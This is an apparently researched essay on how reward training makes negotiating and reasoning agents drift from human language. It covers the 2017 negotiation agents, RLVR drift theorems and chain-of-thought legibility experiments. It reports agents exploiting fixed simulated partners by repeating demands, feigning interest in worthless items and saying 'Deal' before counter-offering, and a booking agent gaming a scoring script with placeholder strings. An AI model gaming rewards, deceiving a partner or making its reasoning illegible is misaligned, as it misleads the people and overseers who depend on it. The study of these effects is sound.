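A negotiator trained first on human dialogues mostly writes English, so the pull towards likelier options initially favours English. This pull should narrow the agent's phrasing more than it corrupts it. But if an odd phrase becomes the likelier option by chance, as in 3% of runs, the pull then favours that phrase. A real network also makes thousands of such choices and uses the same parameters across contexts, so a success with a doubled word in one sentence can make doubled words more likely in others.

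### Drift that pays

So far the odd wording has earned exactly as much as the English one. If it earns more, the average change in its logit is no longer zero. In the two-way example, if the odd wording earns one extra point, its logit is expected to rise by 0.09 times the step size at the first dialogue. Most runs should then switch to the odd wording, with luck affecting only how soon.

*Rethinking Action Spaces* gives a clear example from the negotiation game. Its word-by-word reward training followed the 2017 method, including the fixed partner and the rounds of imitation.

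| | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 3.75 | 7.61 |
| Dialogues ending in agreement | 59% | 86% |
| Perplexity on human text | 5.23 | 8.23 |
| Different replies used across the test scenarios | 109 | 5 |

The agent had found a loophole in which the simulated partner eventually gave in if the agent insisted on the hat and the ball several times. Because repeating the demand produced good deals, REINFORCE would strengthen the repetition on average, in addition to any strengthening by chance.

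Gains from reward training don't necessarily carry over to negotiations with people. Reward training raised the average score of Lewis and colleagues' agent from 5.4 to 7.1 against the supervised model, but its average against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3, largely because more people walked away without a deal.

*Rethinking Action Spaces* also trained agents on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about booking trains, hotels and other services. A script checked the agent's replies for the information the user had requested, and the rest of the conversation stayed as recorded, so nobody had to understand the replies. Without rounds of imitation, the agent learned to output strings of placeholders for train numbers, places and days. The script rewarded this structural drift, and the agent's success rate rose from 61% to 79% while its perplexity on human text rose from 3.98 to 17.11.

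Experiments could distinguish these two causes of drift. If the wording drifts by chance, separate runs should develop different oddities, and replacing an odd phrase with plain English shouldn't lower the score, provided the partner reads both equally well. If the drift improves the score, the replacement should lower it. Neither test accompanies the 2017 transcript, so we can't tell from it whether "to me to me" helped the agent.

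### Three theorems about outcome rewards

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied how far language can drift when the reward depends on outcomes. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks a model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. The model writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering, but that text is not itself rewarded. The set-up resembles the negotiation game, with the chain of thought in place of the messages and the answer in place of the deal.

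They define the language drift of a model $\pi$ as its expected KL divergence from human language:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{(HL)}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $P^{(HL)}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for it. Nobody can compute this distribution, and Sullivan and Koller treat it as a fixed but unknown reference. The human distribution comes first, as in Lewis and colleagues' perplexity test, so the rise of about 0.10 bits per word in that test counts as drift by this definition.

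Under this definition, an agent that only ever wrote one perfect English sentence would have infinite drift, because it would give zero probability to everything else people write. So a large value doesn't necessarily mean the agent's text is hard to read.

Sullivan and Koller's first theorem is that outcome rewards allow unbounded drift. To prove it, they imagine a model that always writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write and then gives the best answer. As more of this model is mixed into the starting one, the drift grows without limit and the expected reward never falls. The proof shows that such a path exists, but not that any training algorithm would take it. Sullivan and Koller say explicitly that the reward allows drift but does not by itself cause it.

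The second theorem puts a finite limit on drift under supervised training. Such training raises the average log probability that the model gives to a fixed set of example texts, or at least doesn't lower it. A model that gave almost no probability to ordinary human text would score very badly on examples of it. The proof assumes that every possible text has some probability, however small, in both the data and the starting model. The limit may still be large. A model trained on strange examples would learn to write strangely, but it couldn't drift arbitrarily far from human language while still fitting them.

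According to the third theorem, for every limit on drift there is a looser limit that allows a higher best possible expected reward. The policy with the highest reward always gives the best answer. People sometimes give wrong answers, so that policy assigns zero probability to some things people write, which makes its drift infinite. Moving a model under a drift limit part of the way towards that policy always raises its reward.

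Nothing in this argument concerns wording. Take a task that people get right 90% of the time, and a model that keeps their wording exactly but gives wrong answers less often. Its drift then depends only on its accuracy:

| Model's accuracy | Drift in bits per answer |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.21 |
| 99.9% | 0.53 |
| 99.99% | 0.86 |
| 100% | Infinite |

A person might have written any of this model's sentences. The theorem guarantees some loss here, but a cap of 0.53 bits would lower the model's accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. On a task that people get right only 1% of the time, reaching 99% accuracy takes at least 6.5 bits, so a strict cap could lower accuracy much more. The third theorem doesn't show how much reward is lost in practice, and Sullivan and Koller say they have not established how steep the trade-off is.

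Their reply to the complaint about wording is that most human reasoning on very hard tasks leads to wrong answers. If a model kept that reasoning but followed it with right answers, its words would have to mean something different from what they mean to people. This is a good point about tasks that nearly everyone fails, but on tasks where some people succeed, a model could reason as those people do.

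### Thirty training runs on word problems

Sullivan and Koller then trained three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school maths problems. None of the models had previously been trained to follow instructions. They trained each model with rewards and, separately, with supervised training on worked solutions, using five random seeds per method, for a total of 30 runs.

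The researchers couldn't compute the KL divergence, so they measured legibility instead. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and gave each fragment, without the question, to three other language models. Those models had to predict the original model's answer, whether or not it was right. Reasoning counted as more legible when they predicted the answer more often.

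The legibility figures below are areas under the curve of the difference between reward training and supervised training. A negative number means reward training left the reasoning harder to follow than supervised training did. The "Matched" figures are for checkpoints with similar accuracy.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after reward training | 23% | 12% | 79% |
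| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility difference, matched | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility to sister runs, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Legibility to sister runs, matched | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

Llama and Gemma wrote less legibly after reward training than after supervised training, but Qwen did not. Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference to what each model had to learn. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, but it kept writing new questions after answering, and the scoring program counted only its last answer. Much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve very few problems at the start, so they had to find new behaviour, and Sullivan and Koller propose that new ways of writing arise as a side effect of that search. The results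 fit this explanation, but they cover only three models, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than its starting accuracy.

The drift was mild. In a problem about a dog's $100 visit to the groomer with a 30% discount, Llama wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100" but still reached the correct answer, $70. In another, it subtracted 2 from 25 by writing "2 - 25 = 23". These read more like errors in meaning than broken English. Sullivan and Koller also checked that the models' answers depended on the reasoning. When they swapped in a chain of thought from a different question, the original answer became much less probable.

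However, the legibility score may reflect wordiness as well as language, which could explain some of the gap. The score depends partly on how early in the text a reader can guess the answer. In the printed examples, the reward-trained Llama often restates the question at length before it calculates, and the first half of a wordy solution gives a reader less information about the answer than the first half of a terse one.

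For the last two rows of the table, Sullivan and Koller replaced the outside readers with models from the other four runs of the same kind. Reward-trained Llama and Gemma models were worse at following one another's reasoning than supervised ones were, although all of them had started from the same model and trained on the same problems. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. Random drift would have this effect, while the supervised runs had a common target that kept them similar. But reasoning that had become harder for any reader to follow would also score badly with the other runs, so the result supports their conclusion but doesn't prove it.

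The paper lists several limits. The models were small, and the experiments used only one dataset. The drift was far milder than the illegible passages that researchers have found in the reasoning of some leading models. The experiments bear on the first two theorems and the hypothesis about new tasks, but none tests the third theorem. The outside readers were only a rough stand-in for human language, since they had also drifted by an unknown amount.

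### From private reasoning to bargaining

The comparison with chains of thought applies only partly to negotiation. During training, a chain of thought has to be useful only to the model that wrote it, and that model can change how it reads along with how it writes. A negotiator's message has to get another player to accept the deal and enter the matching division.

This rules out the method used to prove the first theorem. An agent that always sent the message people would be least likely to write would rarely get a matching entry from a partner that reads English, so its reward would fall. The partner therefore constrains the agent's messages, but how tightly depends on whether the partner is also learning.

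The constraint still leaves the agent some freedom, because two messages that produce the same responses from the partner earn the same reward. "I'd like the hats" and "can I have the hats" might produce the same responses. With a partner trained on a few thousand dialogues, "hats hats me" might well produce them too. The agent can shift probability freely among such messages, as in the toy case.

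Even the first theorem still holds in a narrow sense. If an agent completely stops using one of two equivalent messages, its drift is infinite by Sullivan and Koller's definition, but its reward doesn't change. This kind of drift isn't very worrying, because both messages may be perfectly good English. Whether people can still understand the agent depends on which odd messages its partner accepts, and the theorems don't cover that.

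It's also unclear whether bargaining is a new task in their sense. A supervised negotiator can already write offers and refusals, and it could raise its score a lot by refusing more often. That resembles Qwen's situation and would predict little drift. The rise of 0.10 bits per word in Lewis and colleagues' run fits this, but the run in *Rethinking Action Spaces*, with the same proportion of imitation rounds, moved by about 0.65 bits. The two runs used different networks, and both included imitation, which limits drift, so comparing them isn't a clean test of the hypothesis.

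*Rethinking Action Spaces* also reports results for an agent in which the reward changed only the choice of an internal code for each message, not the network that turned the code into words. That agent earned 7.27 points with a perplexity of 6.14, compared with 7.61 points and a perplexity of 8.23 for word-by-word training. It avoided most of the drift from English while earning about a third of a point less. This comparison covers only one partner and one pair of methods, but it suggests that the trade-off in the third theorem can be mild in a game this simple.

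Having a listener doesn't prevent drift in other games either. The speaker that repeated "camping" in the picture game had a listener, and Lazaridou and colleagues found worse structural drift in it than in any other model they compared. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes a slow loss of grammar and meaning when agents train only to complete a task. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), one model translated into English and a second translated that English into another language. The English drifted dramatically under policy-gradient training, though the second model was learning at the same time and could adjust to whatever the first wrote.

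## What changes when the partner learns too or is held fixed

An odd message earns points only if the partner responds to it well. If the partner's network is frozen after it learns to imitate people, the message has to work on a reader of roughly human English. A partner that is still learning can change how it responds, so the message only has to work on the partner as it is now. Researchers call this co-adaptation, because the speaker and listener both learn and each adapts to the other's habits.

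### How a private phrase catches on

Suppose an agent that wants the three hats happens to write "hats hats me". The phrase can become part of an agent dialect in a few steps:

1. The partner happens to reply "deal", and both players enter a division that gives the speaker the hats. Both score well.
2. Training makes the speaker more likely to write "hats hats me" when it wants the hats.
3. The same dialogue trains the partner, which becomes more likely to reply "deal" to this phrase. Lewis and colleagues built agents that use the same parameters for reading as for writing, so an update to the partner's replies also changes how it reads.
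4. The next time the phrase comes up, the partner is more likely to respond in the way that pays, so the phrase earns more on average than before.
5. In the end, the phrase predicts the deal as reliably as "I'd like the hats" once did. A person would still find it puzzling, but no person takes part in the training, so this costs the agents nothing.

The phrase could just as well have been "I'd like the books", if both players then recorded the hats as going to the speaker. The same steps would then produce semantic drift in perfect English.

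Whether an odd phrase lasts long enough to catch on depends on how well the partner reads it at the start. In a made-up example, a deal is worth 7 points to each player, and a misreading makes their entries conflict, so neither scores. The partner reads the English request correctly 90% of the time, and the speaker uses the odd phrase in 10% of dialogues. The last column shows the average change in the odd phrase's logit per dialogue, before multiplying by the step size.

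| Partner reads the odd phrase as meant | Average score, odd phrase | Average score, English | Average change in the odd phrase's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 1.4 | 6.3 | −0.44 |
| 80% | 5.6 | 6.3 | −0.06 |
| 90% | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0 |
| 99% | 6.9 | 6.3 | +0.06 |

A fixed partner stays on the same row throughout training, while a learning partner tends to move down the table because it is also rewarded when the entries match. On the top row, the logit for the partner's correct reading rises by about 0.11 per dialogue while the speaker's logit for the phrase falls by 0.44, so the speaker will usually drop the phrase before the partner learns it. On the second row, the partner's gain is still 0.11 but the speaker's loss is only 0.06, so the partner is much more likely to learn the phrase in time.

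This suggests that two learning agents would drift in small steps. Once the partner learns a phrase it almost understood, a slightly stranger phrase becomes almost understandable. After enough steps, the agents could be writing messages that the original partner would have misread nearly every time.

The table leaves out that a learning partner would also get better at reading the English request. If it learned to read both phrases perfectly, both would earn the same reward, and chance would decide between them. But some private conventions are more useful than English. For instance, a pair of agents that always takes "I'd like the books" to include the ball avoids some failed deals.

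### What a fixed partner prevents

Lewis and colleagues give only one sentence to the divergence that led them to keep the partner fixed. They report no scores, agreement rates or language measurements for runs in which both agents learned, and they don't say how many runs they tried or how soon the divergence appeared. We therefore don't know how large it was or how reliably it occurred. The published runs combined a fixed partner with rounds of imitation, so their fairly modest drift can't be attributed to the fixed partner alone.

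The reasoning behind the choice is still sound, because a fixed partner can't take part in a new convention. If "hats hats me" leads it to enter the wrong division in four out of five dialogues at the start of training, the phrase will do so just as often at the end.

However, the fixed partner enters a division after any dialogue, even a strange one. It always picks the legal division to which its network assigns the highest probability, so the same dialogue always leads to the same division. If it instead picked at random from the 32 possible divisions of three books, three hats and a ball, a 7-point deal would go through about 3% of the time and earn the speaker 0.2 points on average. Because its choice is predictable, the agent can learn to use an odd string that happens to lead to a division in the agent's favour.

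A fixed partner therefore keeps the agent's messages in English only where the partner interprets messages as people do. The supervised model learned from a few thousand dialogues, nearly all in ordinary sentences, so there is little reason to expect it to interpret broken sentences as a person would.

### Learning the partner's faults

The partner's bargaining habits cause a similar problem, even when the agent's language stays readable. Lewis and colleagues compared the supervised model with the model after reinforcement learning, each with and without rollouts, the planning method that samples several replies and sends the one with the best simulated outcome. The scores below count failed negotiations as zero.

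| System | Its score against the supervised model | The model's score | Agreement | Its score against people | People's score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 | 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Supervised with rollouts | 7.3 | 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 8.3 | 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

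The systems that bargained harder reached agreement more often than the others when their partner was the supervised model, but less often when their partner was a person. The system that combined both methods scored 8.0 in the deals it completed with people, compared with 6.2 for the supervised model, but it lost this advantage because it failed to complete 43% of its negotiations.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that agents trained with reinforcement learning outperform supervised ones in negotiations with people, but this holds only for completed deals. When failed negotiations count as zero, neither reinforcement-learning system beats the supervised model's score of 4.7. Only the supervised model with rollouts does, and its parameters did not change after imitation training.

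The simulated partner was less likely than people to walk away from a stubborn agent. Repeating the same demand every turn, for example, worked better on the supervised model than on people. Rollouts have the same weakness, because they use the agent's own model of dialogue to predict how the other player will respond.

The system with both methods also learned to begin messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this came from the human dialogues, where such openings usually occur near the end and the other player rarely bargains further. The agent may therefore have learned that an offer is more likely to succeed after the word "deal". If so, it was using a word for accepting an offer to get its own offer accepted. This is close to pragmatic drift, and it happened without a learning partner.

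Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, trace the problem to the dataset. Most of the human dialogues end in agreement, so a model that imitates them tends to agree to almost anything, and an agent that practises against it has little reason to learn to compromise. In one example, the pool held two books, a hat and three balls. The supervised partner valued the hat at 7 points and the books at nothing, yet it accepted a demand for the hat and all the balls. That left it with only the books, for 0 points, while the trained agent scored 8.

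Chawla and colleagues also had the trained agent negotiate with a copy of itself. The two got stuck, each asking for its preferred deal and neither seeking a compromise. The agent had trained only against the fixed supervised model, so this kind of deadlock can arise without both agents learning together.

They then trained six versions of the agent, one for each pairing of two rewards with three partners, and tested each in about 100 conversations with people. The standard version, with a selfish reward and the supervised partner, failed to reach a deal 19.8% of the time. A version with the same partner but a reward for fair outcomes failed 5.2% of the time.

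The version that Chawla and colleagues preferred kept the selfish reward but trained against an agent that was already selfish. Any training dialogue that reached 20 messages ended with no points for either side, so an agent that refused to compromise risked earning nothing. This version created more value for both sides, although the six versions didn't differ significantly in the points they earned for themselves. Using a tougher partner in this way doesn't require the partner to learn during the agent's training.

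### Fixed and learning listeners in the picture game

Lazaridou and colleagues compared the two kinds of partner more directly in the picture game. They trained the fixed listener on captions written by people. For each target image, a simple rule picked the caption that shared the fewest words with the other image's captions, and the listener learned to choose the target from that caption. After this training, the listener no longer changed, and its choices only determined the speaker's reward, which was 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one.

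The joint listener learned alongside the speaker. After every round, it received the identity of the target image, so it could learn a new code directly from the right answers. A negotiating partner learns only from its score, so co-adaptation may well be faster in the picture game than in bargaining.

The speakers differed in which part of the network the reward could change. Each started from or included a captioning model, which describes an image regardless of what will appear next to it.

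- **Reward fine-tuning** used the reward to update the captioning model itself, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.
- **Multi-task learning** also updated the captioning model with the reward, while continuing to train it on human captions.
- **Reranking** left the captioning model unchanged. The model proposed 20 captions for the target image, and a separate scoring component chose one. The reward trained only this component.

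Lazaridou and colleagues tested two rerankers. The noisy-channel reranker chooses a caption $s$ with probability

$$\pi(s \mid u,t) \propto p(t \mid s,u)\,p(s \mid u_t)$$

Here $u$ is the pair of images, $t$ indicates which one is the target, and $u_t$ is the target image. The first factor is the speaker's own estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading $s$. The second is the probability of $s$ under the unchanged captioning model. The other reranker, a product of experts, replaces the first factor with a learned score for how well a caption suits the pair of images. The version in the table below ignores the second factor when choosing among the 20 captions.

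The table shows how often each listener chose correctly on difficult pairs, where the two images are similar. The fixed listener in the second column took no part in training.

| Speaker | Trained with the joint listener: joint listener | Fixed listener | People | Trained with the fixed listener: fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | 79% | 77% | 69% | 81% | 75% |
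| Multi-task learning, low weight on captions | 94% | 71% | 71% | 80% | 68% |
| Product-of-experts reranker | 92% | 81% | 81% | 93% | 86% |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 83% | 84% | 86% | 88% | 87% |

Co-adaptation is clearest in multi-task learning. The listener trained with the speaker was right 94% of the time, but the fixed listener and people were right only 71% of the time with the same messages. Much of the information in the messages was therefore lost on anyone who hadn't trained with the speaker.

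Training with the fixed listener reduced this gap between partner and people from 23 points to 12, but only because the partner's success fell. People did no better than before (68%). People's accuracy rose by 5 or 6 points with reward fine-tuning and the product-of-experts reranker, and hardly changed with the noisy-channel reranker. Lazaridou and colleagues collected 400 human judgements for each speaker in the joint condition. If they collected as many in the fixed condition, a difference of 5 or 6 points is about the largest that chance would plausibly produce.

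The choice of what to update mattered more than the choice of listener. People were right 78% of the time with captions from the original model, which had never been trained with a reward. Both speakers that used the reward to update their captioning model did worse, even when they trained with the fixed listener. Both rerankers did better, even when they trained with the joint listener, although in that condition only the noisy-channel reranker's improvement was statistically significant.

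The fixed listener also became a worse stand-in for people once speakers trained against it. Before that training, its accuracy exactly matched people's for multi-task learning and the product-of-experts reranker. Afterwards, its accuracy was higher than people's by 12 and 7 points, respectively. Those speakers had evidently learned to write captions that suited this listener better than they suited people. Similarly, in the negotiation game, scores against the supervised model rose far above scores against people.

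Reranking limits structural drift because the original captioning model could have written every message. Reranking doesn't rule out a private understanding between the agents about which caption to send, as the experiment with human-written captions showed. In an intermediate version of that experiment, the reward also updated the speaker's image-processing network but not the listener's. The listener agent was right 92% of the time and people were right 90% of the time, a smaller gap than when the reward updated both agents' networks.

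The method also works only if at least one of the 20 captions is good. Lazaridou and colleagues warn that a more general language model might produce samples that don't fit the situation at all, and choosing among those wouldn't help. Rollouts in the negotiation game similarly choose among messages from an unchanged model, and they were the only method there that raised the average score against people. Together, these results are a reasonable case for using the reward to choose messages but not to change the model that produces them.

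### Two negotiation studies from 2026

Recent work trains much larger language models to bargain, and two papers from April 2026 both keep the partner fixed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy products from a seller. The seller was the same model, but its parameters didn't change. The buyer's reward for a deal was the share of the bargaining range it captured:

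$$R = \frac{B-P}{|B-C|}$$

Here $B$ is the buyer's budget, $P$ is the agreed price and $C$ is the seller's cost. The buyer earns 1 for buying at the seller's cost when the budget exceeds that cost, and 0 for ending without a deal.

The seller was "regulated", meaning that the program intercepted any reply that went below cost or broke the required format, so the buyer could not learn to exploit these faults. The seller could still be too agreeable in other ways, so Liu and colleagues also tested the buyer against GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model it had never faced. The buyer's average reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41. But when GPT-5.4 played the buyer, it also scored much lower against the GPT-5.4 seller than against the original one (0.18 compared with 0.40), so most of the fall probably came from facing a tougher seller.

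The trained buyer's deal rate fell too, from 92% to 75%, while GPT-5.4's stayed at about 91%. This resembles the 2017 result, in which hard bargaining led to more failures with unfamiliar partners. Liu and colleagues didn't test the buyer with people, so we don't know whether people would walk away even more often.

They set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing in the training objective kept the buyer near its original language. They capped each response at 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) during training, and they prompted both sides to speak concisely and avoid repeating sentences. They report the number of turns per negotiation, but not message length, perplexity, vocabulary or any other measure of wording. They base their claim that the buyer developed advanced persuasion on prices, deal rates, turn counts and sample transcripts.

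The trained buyer's transcript is in ordinary English, with messages of 10 or 11 words. It opens with "Can you sell it for $10? I'm really tight on budget," which is almost the same as a sample message in the buyer's instructions. The sample offers $10 for an apple listed at $15, but the buyer was bidding on a bottle of cologne listed at $70. One transcript can't show whether training made this line a habit, but measuring how often messages repeat across negotiations could.

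Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models first imitated negotiations generated by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, and then learned from rewards by bargaining against a fixed GPT-4.1. The researchers kept the opponent fixed partly to avoid "mode collapse from co-adaptation", in which two learning agents settle into a narrow, degenerate way of playing. They don't report a run with a learning opponent, so the paper doesn't show whether this would happen.

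Unlike Liu and colleagues, they used a KL penalty to preserve language quality, with a weight of 0.05 for the smaller model and 0.005 for the larger one. Their main results cover prices, deal rates and violations of the players' price limits, but not wording or message length, so the results don't show whether the penalty worked. Comparing the two models wouldn't show this either, because training updated all of the smaller model's parameters but less than 1% as many in the larger one.

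The results also don't show the models exploiting their fixed opponent. Imitation raised the smaller model's share of the available surplus as a buyer from 22% to 41% against GPT-4.1, and reward training then lowered it to 20%. Against o3-mini, which was not used in training, the share likewise rose from 11% to 36% and then fell to 12%. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward, which gave zero for surplus whether the model sensibly walked away or accepted a deal at a loss, and so made it more eager to close deals.

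Both designs also separate the formal offer from the conversation. In the first, a buyer adds a tag such as "[BUY] $30" to its message, and in the second, it submits a price through a separate command, so the agents don't need to invent a code for prices. But the words around the offer could become very strange without causing any confusion about the price, and the deal rate might not change. A large language model can also understand abbreviations and broken sentences that the small supervised model of 2017 had probably never seen, so keeping it fixed may do less to keep the other agent writing ordinary English.

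## How shared or opposed interests affect what agents say

An agent can fully understand its partner's message and still have good reason to ignore it. If the partner writes that each hat is worth 3 points to it, the agent can't check the claim, and the partner may gain by exaggerating. How much two agents can usefully tell each other therefore depends on their interests as well as on how well they understand each other's messages.

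### Why listeners discount cheap talk

Economists call messages of this kind cheap talk. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of research on agents that learn to communicate, describes cheap talk as messages that carry no penalty to send, don't commit the sender to any action, and aren't guaranteed to be true. Messages in *Deal or No Deal?* have all three properties. However, the agents' final entries have to match, so an agent that misstates the division it is about to enter usually loses its own points too. It can gain more by lying about how much it values each item.

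Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information cheap talk can convey when interests partly differ. Wolitzky (2024) gives a simple case of their model in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, and a made-up negotiation can illustrate it. A speaker privately knows the value $\theta$ of the hats to itself, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The listener forms an estimate $a$ and wants it to be accurate. The speaker wants the estimate to be too high by an amount $b$, its bias. Their payoffs are

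$$u_{\text{listener}} = -(\theta - a)^2, \qquad u_{\text{speaker}} = -(\theta + b - a)^2$$

If the listener believed every claim, the speaker would add $b$ to the true value. The listener would then do better to subtract $b$, and the speaker would exaggerate more, so exact claims can't stay credible. Coarse claims such as "low" and "high" can. For these to work, a speaker whose value lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be equally happy with either claim. That condition fixes the boundaries:

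$$\theta_{n+1} - \theta_n = \theta_n - \theta_{n-1} + 4b$$

Each range is $4b$ wider than the one below it. With a bias of 0.1, the only possible boundary is 0.3. The listener estimates 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", and a speaker whose value is 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between them.

| Speaker's bias | Most ranges it can credibly distinguish | Boundaries | Listener's typical error (root mean square) |
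|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | None needed | 0 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None possible | 0.29 |

In the last row, the listener does best to ignore the speaker and always guess 0.5. Under pure conflict, anything that helps one player hurts the other. Wolitzky notes that in every equilibrium of such a game, each player gets the same payoff as under "babbling", in which the messages are unrelated to what the speaker knows.

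Babbling is an equilibrium even when the players want exactly the same thing. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker gains nothing by being informative, and if the messages are uninformative, the listener loses nothing by ignoring them. Two learning agents can therefore fail to communicate even though both would benefit.

Agents have more room for honest talk when they bargain over several items than when they make claims about one number. In an example that Wolitzky takes from later research, a seller has two goods, and a buyer will buy at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so it has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a negotiator's partner might believe it when it says it prefers hats to books. But such statements aren't always safe to believe, since the 2017 agents feigned interest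 in worthless items.

The theory applies whatever words the players use. They could replace "low" and "high" with "balls" and "to me" and communicate just as well. Agents with shared interests therefore have a reason to inform each other, but this doesn't give them a reason to use English.

### Agents that start with meaningless symbols

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, tested whether agents that began with no language would learn to use cheap talk. The agents divided a pool of up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. On each turn, an agent proposed a division, and the other could accept it and end the game. If neither accepted within a randomly chosen limit of 4 to 10 turns, both scored zero. Cao and colleagues varied the limit because, with a known limit of ten turns, the first agent could wait until the end and make a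 lopsided offer that the other had to take.

In some versions of the game, each agent saw the other's proposals. In others, it saw only messages of up to six symbols from a vocabulary of 11. The symbols had no meaning except what the agents gave them. There were about 1.8 million possible six-symbol messages, more than enough to represent each of the 216 possible proposals.

Cao and colleagues rewarded selfish agents with the value of their own share, and prosocial agents with the sum of both players' values, $R_A + R_B$. The two agents in each pair learned together, using REINFORCE, over 500,000 batches of 128 games. The table shows their joint reward as a percentage of the highest possible for each pool.

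| Reward | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals | No communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 75% | 87% | 77% |
| Prosocial | 99% | 92% | 95% |

The selfish agents did no better with the symbols than without communication. Most of their messages repeated one fixed symbol, whatever the items were. The prosocial agents used the symbols, which raised their result from 95% to 99%. Most of their advantage over the selfish agents came from the reward itself, since they did very well even without communicating.

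To find out what the messages conveyed, Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to guess each agent's hidden values from them. Chance accuracy was about 20%. For prosocial pairs, the network was right 81% of the time about the agent that moved second but only 26% about the agent that moved first. The second agent had come to communicate its values to the first, which compared them with its own and chose the division. For selfish pairs, the network was right 21% of the time about the second agent and 25% about the first.

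Cooperation didn't prevent repetition in one sample game between prosocial agents. The first agent, which had nothing to convey, sent the same symbol six times on each of its turns.

Shared interests didn't produce a shared language. In one experiment, Cao and colleagues trained a single prosocial agent with a community that included five other prosocial agents. Although all five learned with the same agent, they differed widely in how often they used each pair of symbols, with correlations between them ranging from about −0.23 to 0.27.

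Cao and colleagues suggest that language needs cooperation to emerge, but their experiment supports a narrower claim, because its rules gave selfish agents an unusually strong reason to distrust each other. In the symbols-only games, an agent that accepted was bound by a proposal it couldn't see, so its partner could send any message and still claim the whole pool. The selfish agents did claim everything on each turn, and the one that accepted got nothing. In *Deal or No Deal?*, this strategy would fail because the partner has to enter a matching division.

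In theory, selfish agents can also communicate more than Cao and colleagues suggest. They cite Crawford and Sobel for the view that agents won't communicate once their interests diverge by a finite amount. In the simple model above, communication stops only when the bias reaches 0.25. One of Cao and colleagues' results is also hard to explain if the channel was useless. When they allowed the full ten turns, selfish agents reached 74% of the possible joint reward with symbols and only 23% without communication. The reason for this gap is unclear.

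Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, tested the claim about cooperation more directly, using a sender-receiver game in which they could vary how much the players' interests conflicted. Agents trained with standard algorithms learned to communicate even when they partly competed, and they communicated less as the conflict grew, much as the theory predicts. The paper also distinguishes communication from manipulation. A message can change what the listener does without helping the listener, so evidence of influence isn't enough to show that two agents are cooperating through language.

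They then returned to the negotiation game but couldn't reproduce Cao and colleagues' result with the symbol channel. They found that one selfish agent gained by hiding its proposals, which gave it a reason not to communicate. When they changed the rule for ending the game, selfish agents did learn to communicate. So the original failure probably came at least partly from the game's rules, and agents may need only some common interest to develop a useful code.

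### Training GPT-3.5 on its own best games

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, started with a model that already wrote fluent English. That also makes babbling less likely at the start, because the listener already connects words with their usual meanings. They used the books, hats and balls of *Deal or No Deal?* but changed how much each player cared about the other's score. If the players' shares are worth $X$ and $Y$ to them, the rewards are

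$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y, \qquad R_2 = Y + \lambda X$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the original semi-competitive game. A value of 1 makes the players fully cooperative, and −1 makes them pure opponents. Take the pool from the 2017 conversation described earlier, in which one player valued books most and the other valued hats most:

| Deal | Semi-competitive ($\lambda = 0$) | Cooperative ($\lambda = 1$) | Strictly competitive ($\lambda = -1$) |
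|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes the books, player 2 the rest | 6 and 7 | 13 each | −1 and 1 |
| Player 1 takes the books and hats, player 2 the ball | 9 and 1 | 10 each | 8 and −8 |

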